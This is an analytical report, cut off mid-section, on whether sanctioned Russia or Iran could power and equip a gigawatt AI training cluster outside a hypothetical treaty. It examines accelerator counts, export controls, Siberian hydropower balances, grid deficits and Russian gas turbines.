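# Russia and Iran as sanctioned hosts for large AI compute

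## What a gigawatt training cluster needs, and why Russia and Iran are considered

A training cluster is a data centre, or a group of neighbouring ones, where many thousands of processors work together to produce one AI model. A gigawatt cluster draws about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The city of San Diego draws around 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In the autumn of 2024 the largest known AI site was about a fifth the size of a gigawatt cluster. By November 2026 at least three American sites had reached a gigawatt.

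Russia and Iran have the two largest natural gas reserves in the world, so both have enough fuel for a gigawatt training cluster. Both are also under sanctions that cut them off from most of the other things a cluster needs. Whether either country could host one outside an international agreement on AI depends largely on whether the advantage of its gas outweighs the effect of the sanctions.

### What the site contains

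Developers train a model by passing a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers after each batch. The arithmetic is repetitive, and accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, do it much faster than ordinary processors. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia and Ascend chips from China's Huawei. One accelerator would need centuries to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among many thousands of them. The accelerators exchange their results after every batch, so a slow connection to any one of them delays the rest.

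The network therefore matters nearly as much as the chips. The DGX H100, a standard NVIDIA server, holds eight H100 accelerators. Four switch chips inside it let the accelerators exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, and eight network cards, one per accelerator, connect the server to the rest of the cluster. The cluster also needs switches, optical cables and storage outside the servers. A buyer who obtains the accelerators without this equipment has many separate computers, which are of little use for training one large model.

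Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, concentrated in a very small space. A current rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans alone cannot cool such a rack, so builders pipe liquid to the chips and install large cooling units outside the halls. The DGX H100 needs room air between 5 and 30°C, which is hard to maintain in an Iranian summer without heavy chilling. Nvidia's newest racks can run with an inlet temperature of 45°C, so hot weather would be less of an obstacle for a host that could get them.

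The site also needs firm power, meaning supply it can rely on at every hour of the year. A large training run lasts weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model as they go, so a power cut need not destroy the whole run, but frequent cuts leave very expensive chips idle. Firm power is difficult to arrange even in the United States. At least three of the seven sites in Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will burn gas on the premises to avoid long queues for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A power station that serves one customer in this way is called a captive plant, and it is the obvious model for a country with plenty of gas and a weak grid.

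### The basic sum

A constant draw of one gigawatt over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Real sites use less because some machines are always idle or under repair. Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would be between 5.3 and 7.0 TWh a year. This lower range is a fair guide to the fuel bill. But the host must set aside enough generating plant for the full gigawatt, since the cluster may draw that much at any moment, so 8.76 TWh is the safer number for planning.

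Converting the gigawatt into a number of chips takes two divisions.

The first step is to divide the site's power by its overhead ratio (PUE), which is total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a ratio at peak load of 1.2 for the most experienced operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, which would include a Russian or Iranian builder. At a ratio of 1.4, about 714 MW of a site's 1,000 MW reaches the computers.

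The second division is by the watts that each accelerator needs, including its share of the server and the network. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but the server around it has processors, memory and fans of its own. Nvidia gives the eight-chip server a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per accelerator. Epoch AI adds 14% for switches and other machines outside the servers, which brings the total to about 1,454 watts:

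1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1.4 ÷ (1,275 W × 1.14) ≈ 490,000 accelerators

With the better overhead ratio of 1.2, the number of H100s rises to about 570,000. Since 10.2 kilowatts is a maximum, an operator willing to run close to the limit could fit somewhat more. As a rule of thumb, each H100 takes about two kilowatts from the power station, nearly three times its own rating.

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so a count of chips can mislead. Computing capacity is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calculates a chip's value by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure, which is about 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3. The unit measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and networking, so two clusters with the same total may train at different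 speeds, but it is the best common measure available. By this measure, 490,000 H100s would have been roughly one fortieth of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

### What the largest sites hold in 2026

The H100 is a 2022 design, and companies with free access to the market no longer build their largest sites around it. The table gives Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates for four American sites. "IT power" is the part of the supply that reaches the computers, and the last column divides it by computing capacity. The figure for real H100s, calculated above, is 1,454 watts.

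| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 851 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so small differences between the rows mean little. The gap between New Carlisle and the others is larger because Amazon filled that site with its own Trainium chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

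Abilene is the easiest site to analyze because its builder, Crusoe, has disclosed the number of chips. Each of the eight buildings holds 50,000 Blackwell accelerators, 400,000 in all, and the site draws about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling. Scaled down to one gigawatt, it would have about 330,000 accelerators with the capacity of 850,000 H100s. Compared with the basic calculation, that is fewer chips, each drawing more power, with about 70% more total computing capacity.

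The next generation, Rubin, is now in full production. NVIDIA states that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators, each with nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100. A gigawatt site would then hold 400,000 of them, or about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. This is best treated as an upper limit, because it is based on the manufacturer's figure for a site of its own design. Epoch AI projects that the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, due in late 2028, will have 4.2 million H100-equivalents on two gigawatts, or 2.1 million per gigawatt.

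A gigawatt site takes between 330,000 and 490,000 accelerators in each of these generations, so newer chips do little to reduce the number that a country unable to buy them openly would have to obtain. They do give the finished site more computing power. A host that could find only H100s would need about 2.3 gigawatts to match Colossus 2 as it stands today. That gap will grow, since the capacity of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt of older chips that began running in 2029 would still be powerful, but well behind the leading sites.

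### Where treaties stand in December 2026

No treaty limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model. The first legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, deals instead with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control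 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The most definite result was that both leaders want a human involved in any major military action, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not restrict training.

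A host "outside any treaty" is therefore hypothetical. The phrase means a state that has not signed an agreement on AI training when the main chip-making and chip-buying powers have. If the United States and China had not signed, a developer who disliked the rules could build in Texas or Inner Mongolia and would have no reason to consider Siberia. Researchers' published proposals set limits far below a gigawatt, so a site of this size would be a flagrant breach for any member.

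China's signature on a treaty would change the supply of chips to Russia and Iran the most. China does not take part in Western sanctions on either country, and its companies can sell there if they accept the risk of American penalties. If China joined a treaty, it would have its own reason to keep accelerators away from non-members, so the supply could well be tighter than it is now.

### Sanctions and export controls

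Export controls are laws that ban the sale of listed goods to a country or require a licence for it. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment for Russia, and its policy was to refuse most applications. The rule also covers goods from foreign factories that rely on American tools or designs, which includes practically every advanced chip from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its accelerators made. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to Russia or China. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted their own controls, and later rounds added industrial equipment, including gas turbines.

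Secondary sanctions penalize companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned country. A US executive order of December 2023 applied them to foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry, which now risk losing access to the dollar system. The order affects far more than weapons, because a bank in Shanghai or Dubai may decide that no Russian purchase of advanced electronics is worth the risk. Russian law permits parallel import, which means bringing in goods without the maker's consent, usually through third countries.

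The restrictions on Iran are older and wider. The United States has banned nearly all trade with Iran since 1995, and after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 it restored secondary sanctions on Iranian oil and banking. United Nations sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, a month after France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of serious breaches of the agreement and began the procedure known as snapback. The European Union then restored its own measures. The UN resolutions target arms, missiles and nuclear goods, while American law does the most to keep accelerators out of Iran. Russia and China, the two states most likely to supply Iran, regard the return of the UN sanctions as void, so the resolutions do little to restrain them.

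In late 2026 both countries remain under heavy sanctions, and the United States has also tightened its controls on accelerators for China, their most likely middleman. Bessent said in November that the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again that week, including those for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Apart from smuggled chips, those that reached Russia or Iran through China would therefore probably be of the H100's class or Chinese-made. For such a host, the basic calculation of 490,000 accelerators is more realistic than the figures for Blackwell and Rubin.

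### The case for considering them, and the objection

Russia and Iran are considered partly because they have a great deal of gas and low domestic electricity prices. A training cluster can be built where the energy is, even far from the model's users, because the finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disks.

Low electricity prices are a weaker attraction than they seem. At an illustrative 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, 8.76 TWh a year costs about $440 million, while Epoch AI estimates that the site costs roughly $30 billion to build. Free electricity for five years would save a developer only about 7% of that building cost. Fuel would matter more if it let a host bring a gigawatt into service quickly, but speed depends much more on power stations and equipment than on the price of gas.

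The political part of the case is stronger. Members of a treaty would presumably pressure outsiders by refusing them chips, credit and trade. Such threats work on a country with something to lose. Malaysia already has one of the five largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, and the United Arab Emirates is building a Stargate site meant to reach two million H100-equivalents in 2028. An American ban on accelerators would stop either site from growing. Russia and Iran have no legal supply of American accelerators to lose, and their main banks have already lost most of their access to Western finance. The additional penalty they would face for defying a treaty might therefore be small.

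Russia and Iran still have a good deal to lose in their relations with China, because both depend on selling oil and China is a leading buyer from each. Threats from Washington may have lost most of their force, but a threat from Beijing would be new, and China is a signatory under the definition above.

The main objection is that the sanctions that make Russia and Iran hard to threaten also restrict their access to the equipment a cluster needs. They would need turbines or engines to generate electricity from gas, and accelerators to train a model. A state with nothing left to forfeit is, almost by definition, one that few suppliers will sell to. The argument from defiance explains why such a government might want to host a cluster, but not whether it could build one.

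A host for a gigawatt training cluster would need five things. The first is a gigawatt of firm power, available even in the worst hour of the year without causing blackouts for the host's own population. The second is the turbines, transformers and cooling plant to produce and use that power, which the host would have to obtain despite export controls. The third is 330,000 to 490,000 accelerators and their networking equipment, either smuggled in or obtained from China. The fourth is about $30 billion at American prices, and probably more through intermediaries, in a form that sellers will accept. The fifth is the ability to keep the site running for the months that a training run takes, even though other states can find and strike it.

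## How much Siberian hydropower is free

Siberia is the first place in Russia to look for a gigawatt of firm power. Soviet planners dammed the Yenisei and the Angara, the river that drains Lake Baikal, and built aluminium smelters nearby to use the electricity. Power there is cheap, and the cold climate makes cooling easy for most of the year. But the smelters are still running, and most of the dams' output is already sold.

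### The dams, the smelters and the lines

Six dams matter for a project of this size. The outputs below are rounded long-term averages.

| Dam | River | Installed capacity | Output in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayano-Shushenskaya | Yenisei | 6,400 MW | 23 TWh |
| Krasnoyarsk | Yenisei | 6,000 MW | 20 TWh |
| Bratsk | Angara | 4,500 MW | 23 TWh |
| Ust-Ilimsk | Angara | 3,840 MW | 22 TWh |
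| Boguchany | Angara | 3,000 MW | 18 TWh |
| Irkutsk | Angara | about 700 MW | 4 TWh |

The six dams together produce about 110 TWh a year. All Russian hydropower plants generated 212 TWh in 2024, according to the Energy Ministry's draft six-year plan for the national grid, *Схема и программа развития электроэнергетических систем России на 2026–2031 годы* (2025). A gigawatt cluster, at the planning figure of 8.76 TWh a year, would use about 8% of the dams' output.

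The dams can produce only about half the energy that their installed capacity implies. Running at full power all year, they would generate over 210 TWh, but the rivers don't carry enough water for that. A dam can deliver a great deal of power for a few hours, but its yearly output depends on rain and snow. For a cluster that runs day and night, yearly output matters more than peak power.

Aluminium smelters have the same need. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, and the molten contents of the smelting pots freeze if the power fails for more than a few hours, so a smelter draws nearly the same load around the clock all year. *Энергосистема Красноярского края и Республики Тыва*, the draft plan for the Krasnoyarsk region for 2026–2031 by the national grid operator, СО ЕЭС, has the best regional figures. Rusal's Krasnoyarsk smelter drew up to 2,026 MW in 2024, which is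 twice the load of a gigawatt cluster and more than a quarter of the region's peak demand. A newer smelter at Boguchany drew 492 MW, and its second stage, due in 2025, has a connection for 600 MW more. Other large smelters are at Bratsk, Sayanogorsk, Taishet and near Irkutsk.

High-voltage lines connect the Krasnoyarsk region fairly well to its neighbours, including four 500-kilovolt lines to the Irkutsk region. Further south-east, the grid is much weaker. The lines from Bratsk south to the city of Irkutsk can carry a combined 2,197 MW. The limit is 650 MW from Irkutsk to Buryatia, on the far side of Lake Baikal, and 342 MW from Buryatia to Chita, the capital of Zabaykalsky Krai. With one line out for repair, the three limits fall to 1,792, 295 and 210 MW.

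### Why a wet year is not firm power

In September 2026 the reservoirs on the Angara and Yenisei held 126% of the normal amount of water, enough for the dams to run at maximum output through the winter. Alexei Khlebov, who heads the grid operator's Siberian branch, gave that figure at a government meeting, and the business news agency ПРАЙМ reported it in *Энергопотребление дата-центров в Сибири упало на 3,6 миллиардов кВтч* (2026). A developer who needed power only for that winter could probably have had it, but few would spend $30 billion on a site that could expect only one good winter.

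Hydropower output differs between wet and dry years by about as much electricity as the cluster would use. In the Krasnoyarsk region, where the Krasnoyarsk and Boguchany dams produce practically all the hydropower, output fell from 41.9 TWh in 2021 to 35.0 TWh in 2022. That drop of about 7 TWh equals the upper end of a gigawatt site's actual annual use. Thermal plants, mostly coal-fired, raised their output by 11 TWh in 2022 to cover the loss and some growth in demand. By 2024, hydropower output had recovered only to 38.6 TWh.

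The reservoirs can smooth some of this. The Bratsk reservoir is among the largest in the world and stores water from one year to the next. Lake Baikal holds far more water, but government rules normally keep its level within a range of about one metre because towns, fisheries and shorelines depend on it. Water that operators release one winter is also unavailable the next.

In a February presentation, СО ЕЭС (2026) forecast the electricity balance for an average year and a dry one. The figures most likely cover the whole Siberian power system, since the data centres they include use more electricity than those in the south-east alone could. With the existing data centres but no new ones, the forecast is a shortfall of 1.0 TWh in an average year and 10.9 TWh in a dry one. Without any data centres, there would be a surplus of 6.4 TWh in an average year and a shortfall of 3.4 TWh in a dry one.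 The proposed Telmamskaya dam would improve each figure by about 1.6 TWh.

Adding a gigawatt cluster to existing demand would raise the average-year shortfall to nearly 10 TWh. If the cluster replaced every data centre now running in the area, the shortfall would still be about 2.4 TWh in an average year and about 12 TWh in a dry one. These figures assume that the cluster draws its full gigawatt all year. At the more typical 60–80%, supply in an average year could just about cover it if every other data centre in the area closed.

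A cluster on the Siberian grid would run mostly on hydropower in July but largely on coal in January, because demand peaks in the coldest weather, when the rivers are frozen and little new water reaches the reservoirs. In the Krasnoyarsk region, the 2024 peak came on a February day averaging −27°C. Prices and output vary with the season. In one week around the start of August 2026, dams supplied 70.8% of Siberia's planned generation and thermal plants 28.7%, according to EnergyLand's *Доля ГЭС в структуре выработки электроэнергии в Сибири превышает 70%*. The thermal share had averaged nearly 50% over the preceding year.

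### Which regions have power to spare

The grid operator calculates a winter balance for each part of the grid that may run short. For south-east Siberia, meaning everything beyond the lines from Bratsk to Irkutsk, the calculation for 2026 goes as follows:

Need: 8,173 MW of peak demand + 409 MW of reserve + 345 MW of exports to Mongolia = 8,927 MW

Supply: 5,272 MW from local plants after breakdowns + 2,197 MW through the lines from Bratsk + 64 MW from the Far East = 7,533 MW

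The declared deficit is the difference, 1,394 MW. The calculation already assumes that cryptocurrency miners obey the bans in the area. The table gives the deficit for three years, first with all lines working and then with one line out. Each area contains the one below it, so the rows should not be added up.

| Area | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-east Siberia (southern Irkutsk region, southern Buryatia, most of Zabaykalsky) | 1,394 / 1,799 MW | 2,364 / 2,769 MW | 1,669 / 2,074 MW |
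| Southern Buryatia and Zabaykalsky | 604 / 959 MW | 1,145 / 1,500 MW | 938 / 1,293 MW |
| Zabaykalsky alone | 173 / 305 MW | 603 / 735 MW | 250 / 382 MW |

The improvement after 2028 comes from three thermal projects totaling 1,305 MW, which the operator expects by 2029. The largest, a 690 MW plant at Usolye near Irkutsk, reached the concrete-pouring stage in July 2026.

A declared deficit includes a reserve and a pessimistic allowance for breakdowns, so it does not mean that blackouts are expected every winter. In a bad week the operator can, for example, load the lines above their normal limit or restrict factories for part of the day. It can also postpone connecting large new customers until new plants and lines are ready, which matters more for a large data center. The shortage was still acute in November 2026, when EastRussia (2026), a news service on the Russian Far East, reported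 that the operator had refused to let a power station in the Irkutsk region take a 150 MW unit out of service for modernization.

The Irkutsk region's capital and south are short of power, while its Bratsk and Ust-Ilimsk dams, in the north-west, are on the better-supplied side of the bottleneck. The operator expects a smaller shortage of 178 MW along the northern end of Lake Baikal in 2031, unless someone builds the Telmamskaya dam.

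The Krasnoyarsk region has the clearest surplus. It had 15,970 MW of installed capacity at the start of 2025, while peak demand in 2024 was 7,157 MW. Its plants produced 70.3 TWh that year and its customers used 53.8 TWh, so about 16.5 TWh went to neighbouring regions. СО ЕЭС declares no general deficit there, only a risk of local cuts along three stretches of lower-voltage line.

That surplus may not last. The operator expects the region's peak demand to reach 8,998 MW and its annual consumption to reach 66.6 TWh by 2031, and it plans no new power stations there after 2025. If output stayed at the 2024 level, the surplus for neighbours would shrink from 16.5 to 3.7 TWh, less than half of what the cluster might need. Such forecasts tend to run high because they count factories that may open late or never. The region's consumption grew by only an estimated 0.2% in 2025 and is forecast to grow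 by more than 6% in 2026. The operator has since forecast that national consumption will grow by 1.87% a year in 2027–2032, according to ПРАЙМ's *В СО ЕЭС оценили рост потребления электроэнергии в России* (2026), slightly below the 2.08% in the earlier plan.

A new national electricity plan, for 2027–2032, was due for approval by 1 December 2026. Deputy energy minister Pyotr Konyushenko said in ПРАЙМ's *Схему развития электроэнергетики России утвердят к 1 декабря* (2026) that its additional power stations are for the Moscow area, Dagestan and isolated grids in the Far East. He did not list Siberia, so the region seems to be relying on plants and lines the government had already approved.

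### What the mining bans freed

Cryptocurrency miners, who run computers around the clock, came to Siberia for the cheap power. The grid operator counts their larger farms as data centres. A mining ban took effect in the south-east in January 2025. The government later made it year-round, until March 2031, in the south of the Irkutsk region and most districts of Buryatia and Zabaykalsky. Similar bans apply in six republics of the North Caucasus and in the four Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed. In the summer of 2026 the government also banned mining in Moscow, the Moscow region and Kursk until 2032. The Krasnoyarsk region has no such ban.

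Aris (2026), in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, wrote that a crackdown on illegal mining had freed 1.5 to 2 gigawatts of power in Siberia and the Far East, and that legitimate data centres were now using it. If so, a gigawatt cluster could run on the power that the miners had used.

The measured drop is much smaller. According to Khlebov, data centres in the Siberian power system used 3.6 TWh less in the twelve months to September 2026, an average of about 410 MW, and he linked the change directly to the mining ban. The operator's list of large mining centres in the south-east, including those with only a connection contract, totals 572 MW, so both figures are roughly half a gigawatt.

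The operator's figures could miss part of the effect, because illegal miners often hide behind household or farm connections, which the operator would not count as data centres. But if a further gigawatt had disappeared from household connections, household consumption should have fallen, and Khlebov reported that it rose in the first eight months of 2026. A cold spell or more electric heating could have masked some of the drop, but it is very unlikely that either masked a gigawatt.

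The larger mistake in the press claim is to treat the freed power as spare. The ban on miners reduced the declared 2026 deficit in south-east Siberia from 1,995 MW to 1,394 MW, so the region is still short of power and its remaining customers can use all that was freed. СО ЕЭС itself warns that giving the freed capacity to other customers may require new power stations.

### What the electricity costs

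Wholesale electricity is cheaper in Siberia than in European Russia or the Far East. EnergyLand reports average prices for one week in summer 2026 of 1,434 roubles per megawatt-hour in Siberia, 1,991 in European Russia and the Urals, and 3,117 in the Far East. At the September exchange rate of 84.25 roubles to the dollar, these prices are about 1.7, 2.4 and 3.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

A data centre would pay more than this. The wholesale price covers only the energy, and customers also pay for keeping generating capacity available and for using the grid. Aris quotes 4.5 to 6.5 cents in special economic zones in the Far East, which seems a better guide to the full bill, although that region is more expensive and has much less hydropower. At those prices the cluster's electricity would cost between $390 million and $570 million a year, compared with about $150 million at the Siberian wholesale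 price alone.

The Energy Ministry also wants data centres and mining farms above 670 kilowatts to pay for grid capacity they reserve but do not use. From 2027 they would owe transmission charges on at least 70% of their declared capacity, phased in gradually for large sites. The rule would hurt speculators who reserve power they may never need, but it would barely affect a training cluster, which uses about 70% of its declared capacity anyway.

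### The official disagreement

Two ministries have named different regions as having spare power for data centres. In September 2026 the Energy Ministry argued that AI data centres should be built in Siberia, which has enough energy, because slow responses to distant users matter less for AI work. ServerNews' *Минэнерго России предложило строить ИИ ЦОД в Сибири* (2026) gives the ministry's estimate that data centres with about 5 gigawatts of capacity are connected to the Russian grid, and its forecast of 15.3 gigawatts within five years. Antipov's *Российская цифровизация упёрлась в розетку. Дата-центрам не хватает электричества* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said on 12 November that Moscow had almost no capacity left and that the free capacity was in the rest of central Russia and in the Urals.

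The ministries differ partly because the Energy Ministry was talking about AI and spreading load across the country, while Shadayev was talking about ordinary regional data centres, whose customers are mostly in the west and care about response times. Neither was describing a single gigawatt site. The Energy Ministry prefers sites of about 30 MW outside Siberia because they can connect quickly, and it accepts that even 200–300 MW requires much larger grid works.

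Each statement is partly right. Siberia has spare energy west of the Bratsk–Irkutsk bottleneck in a normal or wet year, but a builder who took the ministry's advice and chose Irkutsk or Chita would join a queue. The ministry seems aware that Siberia needs help, since in the same month it was preparing to shift quotas for modernizing old thermal plants towards Siberia and the Far East, according to Коммерсантъ's *Мощность разворачивается на восток* (2026).

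Demand on central Russia's grid reached a record 43.3 gigawatts in the winter of 2025–26, with Moscow and its surroundings accounting for more than 21. Data centres there already take up 1.3 gigawatts, and planned ones have connection agreements for another 1.6, according to www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia*. There may well be room for dozens of ordinary data centres outside Moscow, but a gigawatt cluster would have to compete with the planned ones for power, and Shadayev gave no location with room for one.

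On 24 November President Vladimir Putin added a third answer, ordering the government to approve, by the end of 2026, a programme for building data centres in coal-mining regions, above all the Kuzbass in south-western Siberia and Yakutia in the Far East. Developers would burn coal close to the mine instead of using power from the dams, which avoids the problem of dry years.

### One dam, one smelter and one cluster

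The Krasnoyarsk dam is the natural test, since it is the second largest in the country and one of the biggest smelters stands close by. It produces about 20 TWh in an average year, or an average of 2,300 MW. The smelter, at its highest recorded draw of 2,026 MW, would use 17.7 TWh a year. The dam in fact feeds a shared grid, but on paper the smelter alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of its output:

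20 TWh − 17.7 TWh = 2.3 TWh left over

8.76 TWh − 2.3 TWh = about 6.5 TWh missing

At 60–80% of capacity, the cluster would still be 3 to 4.7 TWh short. The actual gap is a little smaller because the smelter does not draw its maximum all year, but it is larger in a dry year.

The dam could supply both the smelter and the cluster in the coldest hour of the year, but in an average year it does not have enough water to supply both year-round. Together they would draw about 3,030 MW, and the turbines can produce 6,000 MW. Holding that load through the six coldest months would use 13.3 TWh, two-thirds of what the available water can generate in an average year. The other six months would need another 13.3 TWh, and only 6.7 TWh would be left.

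Coal could fill the gap for now. The thermal plants in the Krasnoyarsk region ran at about 52% of their installed capacity in 2024. To produce another 6.5 TWh, they would have to run at about 63%, which is ordinary for a coal plant. But some of these plants also heat cities and run efficiently only in the cold months, and neighbouring regions also draw power from them when the water is low. So a gigawatt of supply is probably available around Krasnoyarsk today, but in most years coal would provide most of it. By 2031 the region's own factories and railways may be using it.

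### How long a connection would take

No existing data centre connection in the Krasnoyarsk region is close to a gigawatt. The largest new one listed by the grid operator is 35 MW. The largest new customer of any kind is the 600 MW second stage of the Boguchany smelter, which has a 500-kilovolt substation and its own dam nearby. A gigawatt cluster would need a similar substation with more transformers, close to the Krasnoyarsk or Boguchany dam.

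In Russia a data centre takes one or two years to build, while a grid connection can take up to ten, according to СИА's *Подключение к электросетям стало главным ограничением для новых ЦОДов* (2026). Congested city grids and ordinary queues cause the longest waits. A project with the president's backing, on a site next to a dam, would go faster, taking perhaps three to four years if the transformers arrive on time.

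The wider Siberian grid is already short of money. The director of Rosseti Siberia, which runs much of the local network, said in ПРАЙМ's *В "Россети Сибирь" рассказали о необходимости дополнительного финансирования* (2026) that the company needs over 100 billion roubles (about $1.2 billion) beyond its five-year budget to relieve overloaded substations and replace old vehicles and machinery. A cluster connected directly to the main 500-kilovolt grid would bypass most of those substations but would compete for the same engineers and equipment.

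Taking power from an aluminium smelter would be quicker. The Krasnoyarsk smelter already has high-voltage lines for twice the cluster's load, and the national grid company rebuilt several of them in 2024. If Rusal closed half of the smelter, a gigawatt would be ready as soon as the computers were, perhaps in one or two years. The energy group En+ owns the Krasnoyarsk dam and is Rusal's largest shareholder, so the government would have to persuade or compel only one group. Russia would lose about half a million tonnes of aluminium a year, roughly an eighth of its output, along with the associated jobs and export income. Siberian aluminium producers were using more electricity in 2026, so there is no idle smelter whose power the cluster could use.

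South-east Siberia would take the longest. The government plans 1,050 MW of new generation in Buryatia and Zabaykalsky and a direct-current line that would bring about 1,500 MW from central Siberia, past the existing bottlenecks. In 2025 the planners had yet to choose sites for the line's converter stations, and En+ was proposing to start its new units in December 2031, according to www1.ru (2025). Together the two projects would add 2,550 MW. The declared deficit with one power line out of service is 2,074 MW, so less than 500 MW would be left, before any allowance for breakdowns at the new plants. A gigawatt cluster near Irkutsk or Chita would probably have to wait until 2032 or later, and even then provide at least half of its own power.

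## Gas, coal and nuclear plants Russia could build for a cluster

If the Siberian dams had no power left to sell, a builder could put up its own power plant. That would also avoid the Russian grid's connection queues and transmission charges, which Стапран (2026), in *ИИ уперся в розетку*, considers a bigger problem for data centres than the price of generation. He puts the data centres that serve Russian citizens, companies and public bodies at 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt cluster would need more than half as much power as all of them together. Russia has ample fuel for such a plant, but its factories make few of the large turbines the plant would need.

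### The gas that lost its market

Russia piped about 140 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas to the European Union in 2021. It piped less than 20 bcm in 2025, after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream pipelines and Ukraine let its transit contract lapse. Gazprom, the state company that controls pipeline exports, cut its production from about 515 bcm in 2021 to about 416 bcm in 2024. Production at the fields that used to supply Europe fell by more, perhaps 120 bcm, because the company's total includes gas for its growing sales to China, which comes from separate fields in eastern Siberia.

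Some of that capacity is gone for good, because wells age and Gazprom has had little reason to drill new ones. Russia could produce roughly 100 bcm more gas a year than it does, give or take a few tens of bcm.

Nearly all of Russia's idle gas lies in the Yamal-Nenets region in the north of West Siberia, in giant fields such as Urengoy, Yamburg, Zapolyarnoye and Bovanenkovo. The cluster could be built elsewhere, because trunk pipelines run from these fields through the Urals and central Russia to the Baltic coast and the western border, and they now have spare capacity. They do not reach Krasnoyarsk or Irkutsk, so the idle gas cannot back up the dams on the Yenisei and the Angara.

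### How much gas a gigawatt burns

The most efficient kind of gas plant is a combined-cycle plant, which uses the fuel's heat twice. At 55% efficiency it would burn the following amount to supply one gigawatt all year, if each cubic metre of gas gives 10 kilowatt-hours of heat (36 megajoules, the lower heating value):

8.76 TWh of electricity ÷ 0.55 = 15.9 TWh of heat

15.9 TWh ÷ 10 kWh per cubic metre = about 1.6 bcm of gas

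Russian companies measure gas at 20°C, where a cubic metre holds slightly less gas. At about 9.3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, the estimate of the cluster's gas use rises to 1.7 bcm, which is still less than 2% of the idle gas.

Even a simple-cycle gas turbine plant with 35% efficiency would need only 2.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year to power a gigawatt cluster. Russia's gas supply could support dozens of such clusters, so a Russian builder could choose generators by how soon they arrive and ignore how much fuel they burn.

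### Why Russia bought its turbines abroad

A large gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes air into a chamber, where burners mix it with natural gas and ignite it. The hot gases spin a turbine, which drives both the compressor and a generator. The gases leave the turbine at more than 500°C, and a combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, which adds about half as much electricity as the first produces.

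The first rows of blades are the hardest parts of a gas turbine to make, and few companies can make them. In the most efficient turbines, the gas around these blades is hotter than the metal's melting point, and they survive only because of internal cooling channels and ceramic coatings.

Soviet factories specialized in steam turbines for coal, gas and nuclear plants. They also made small gas turbines for pipelines and ships, but very few large ones. In the late 2000s the Russian government guaranteed returns to investors who built new power stations, and most of those who wanted combined-cycle plants bought turbines from Siemens of Germany or General Electric of the United States. The foreign machines were more efficient and came with long service contracts. Both companies also set up joint ventures to assemble turbines in Russia, which made relying on them look less risky than it was.

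Siemens Energy and General Electric stopped taking new Russian orders in 2022. Western sanctions then barred the sale of large gas turbines, spare parts and technical help to Russia. Losing the parts and help was almost as serious as losing new turbines, because most large gas turbines in Russian power stations are foreign. Their owners now need replacement blades and burners from Russian workshops, some of which could otherwise be working on new turbines.

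### The two Russian models

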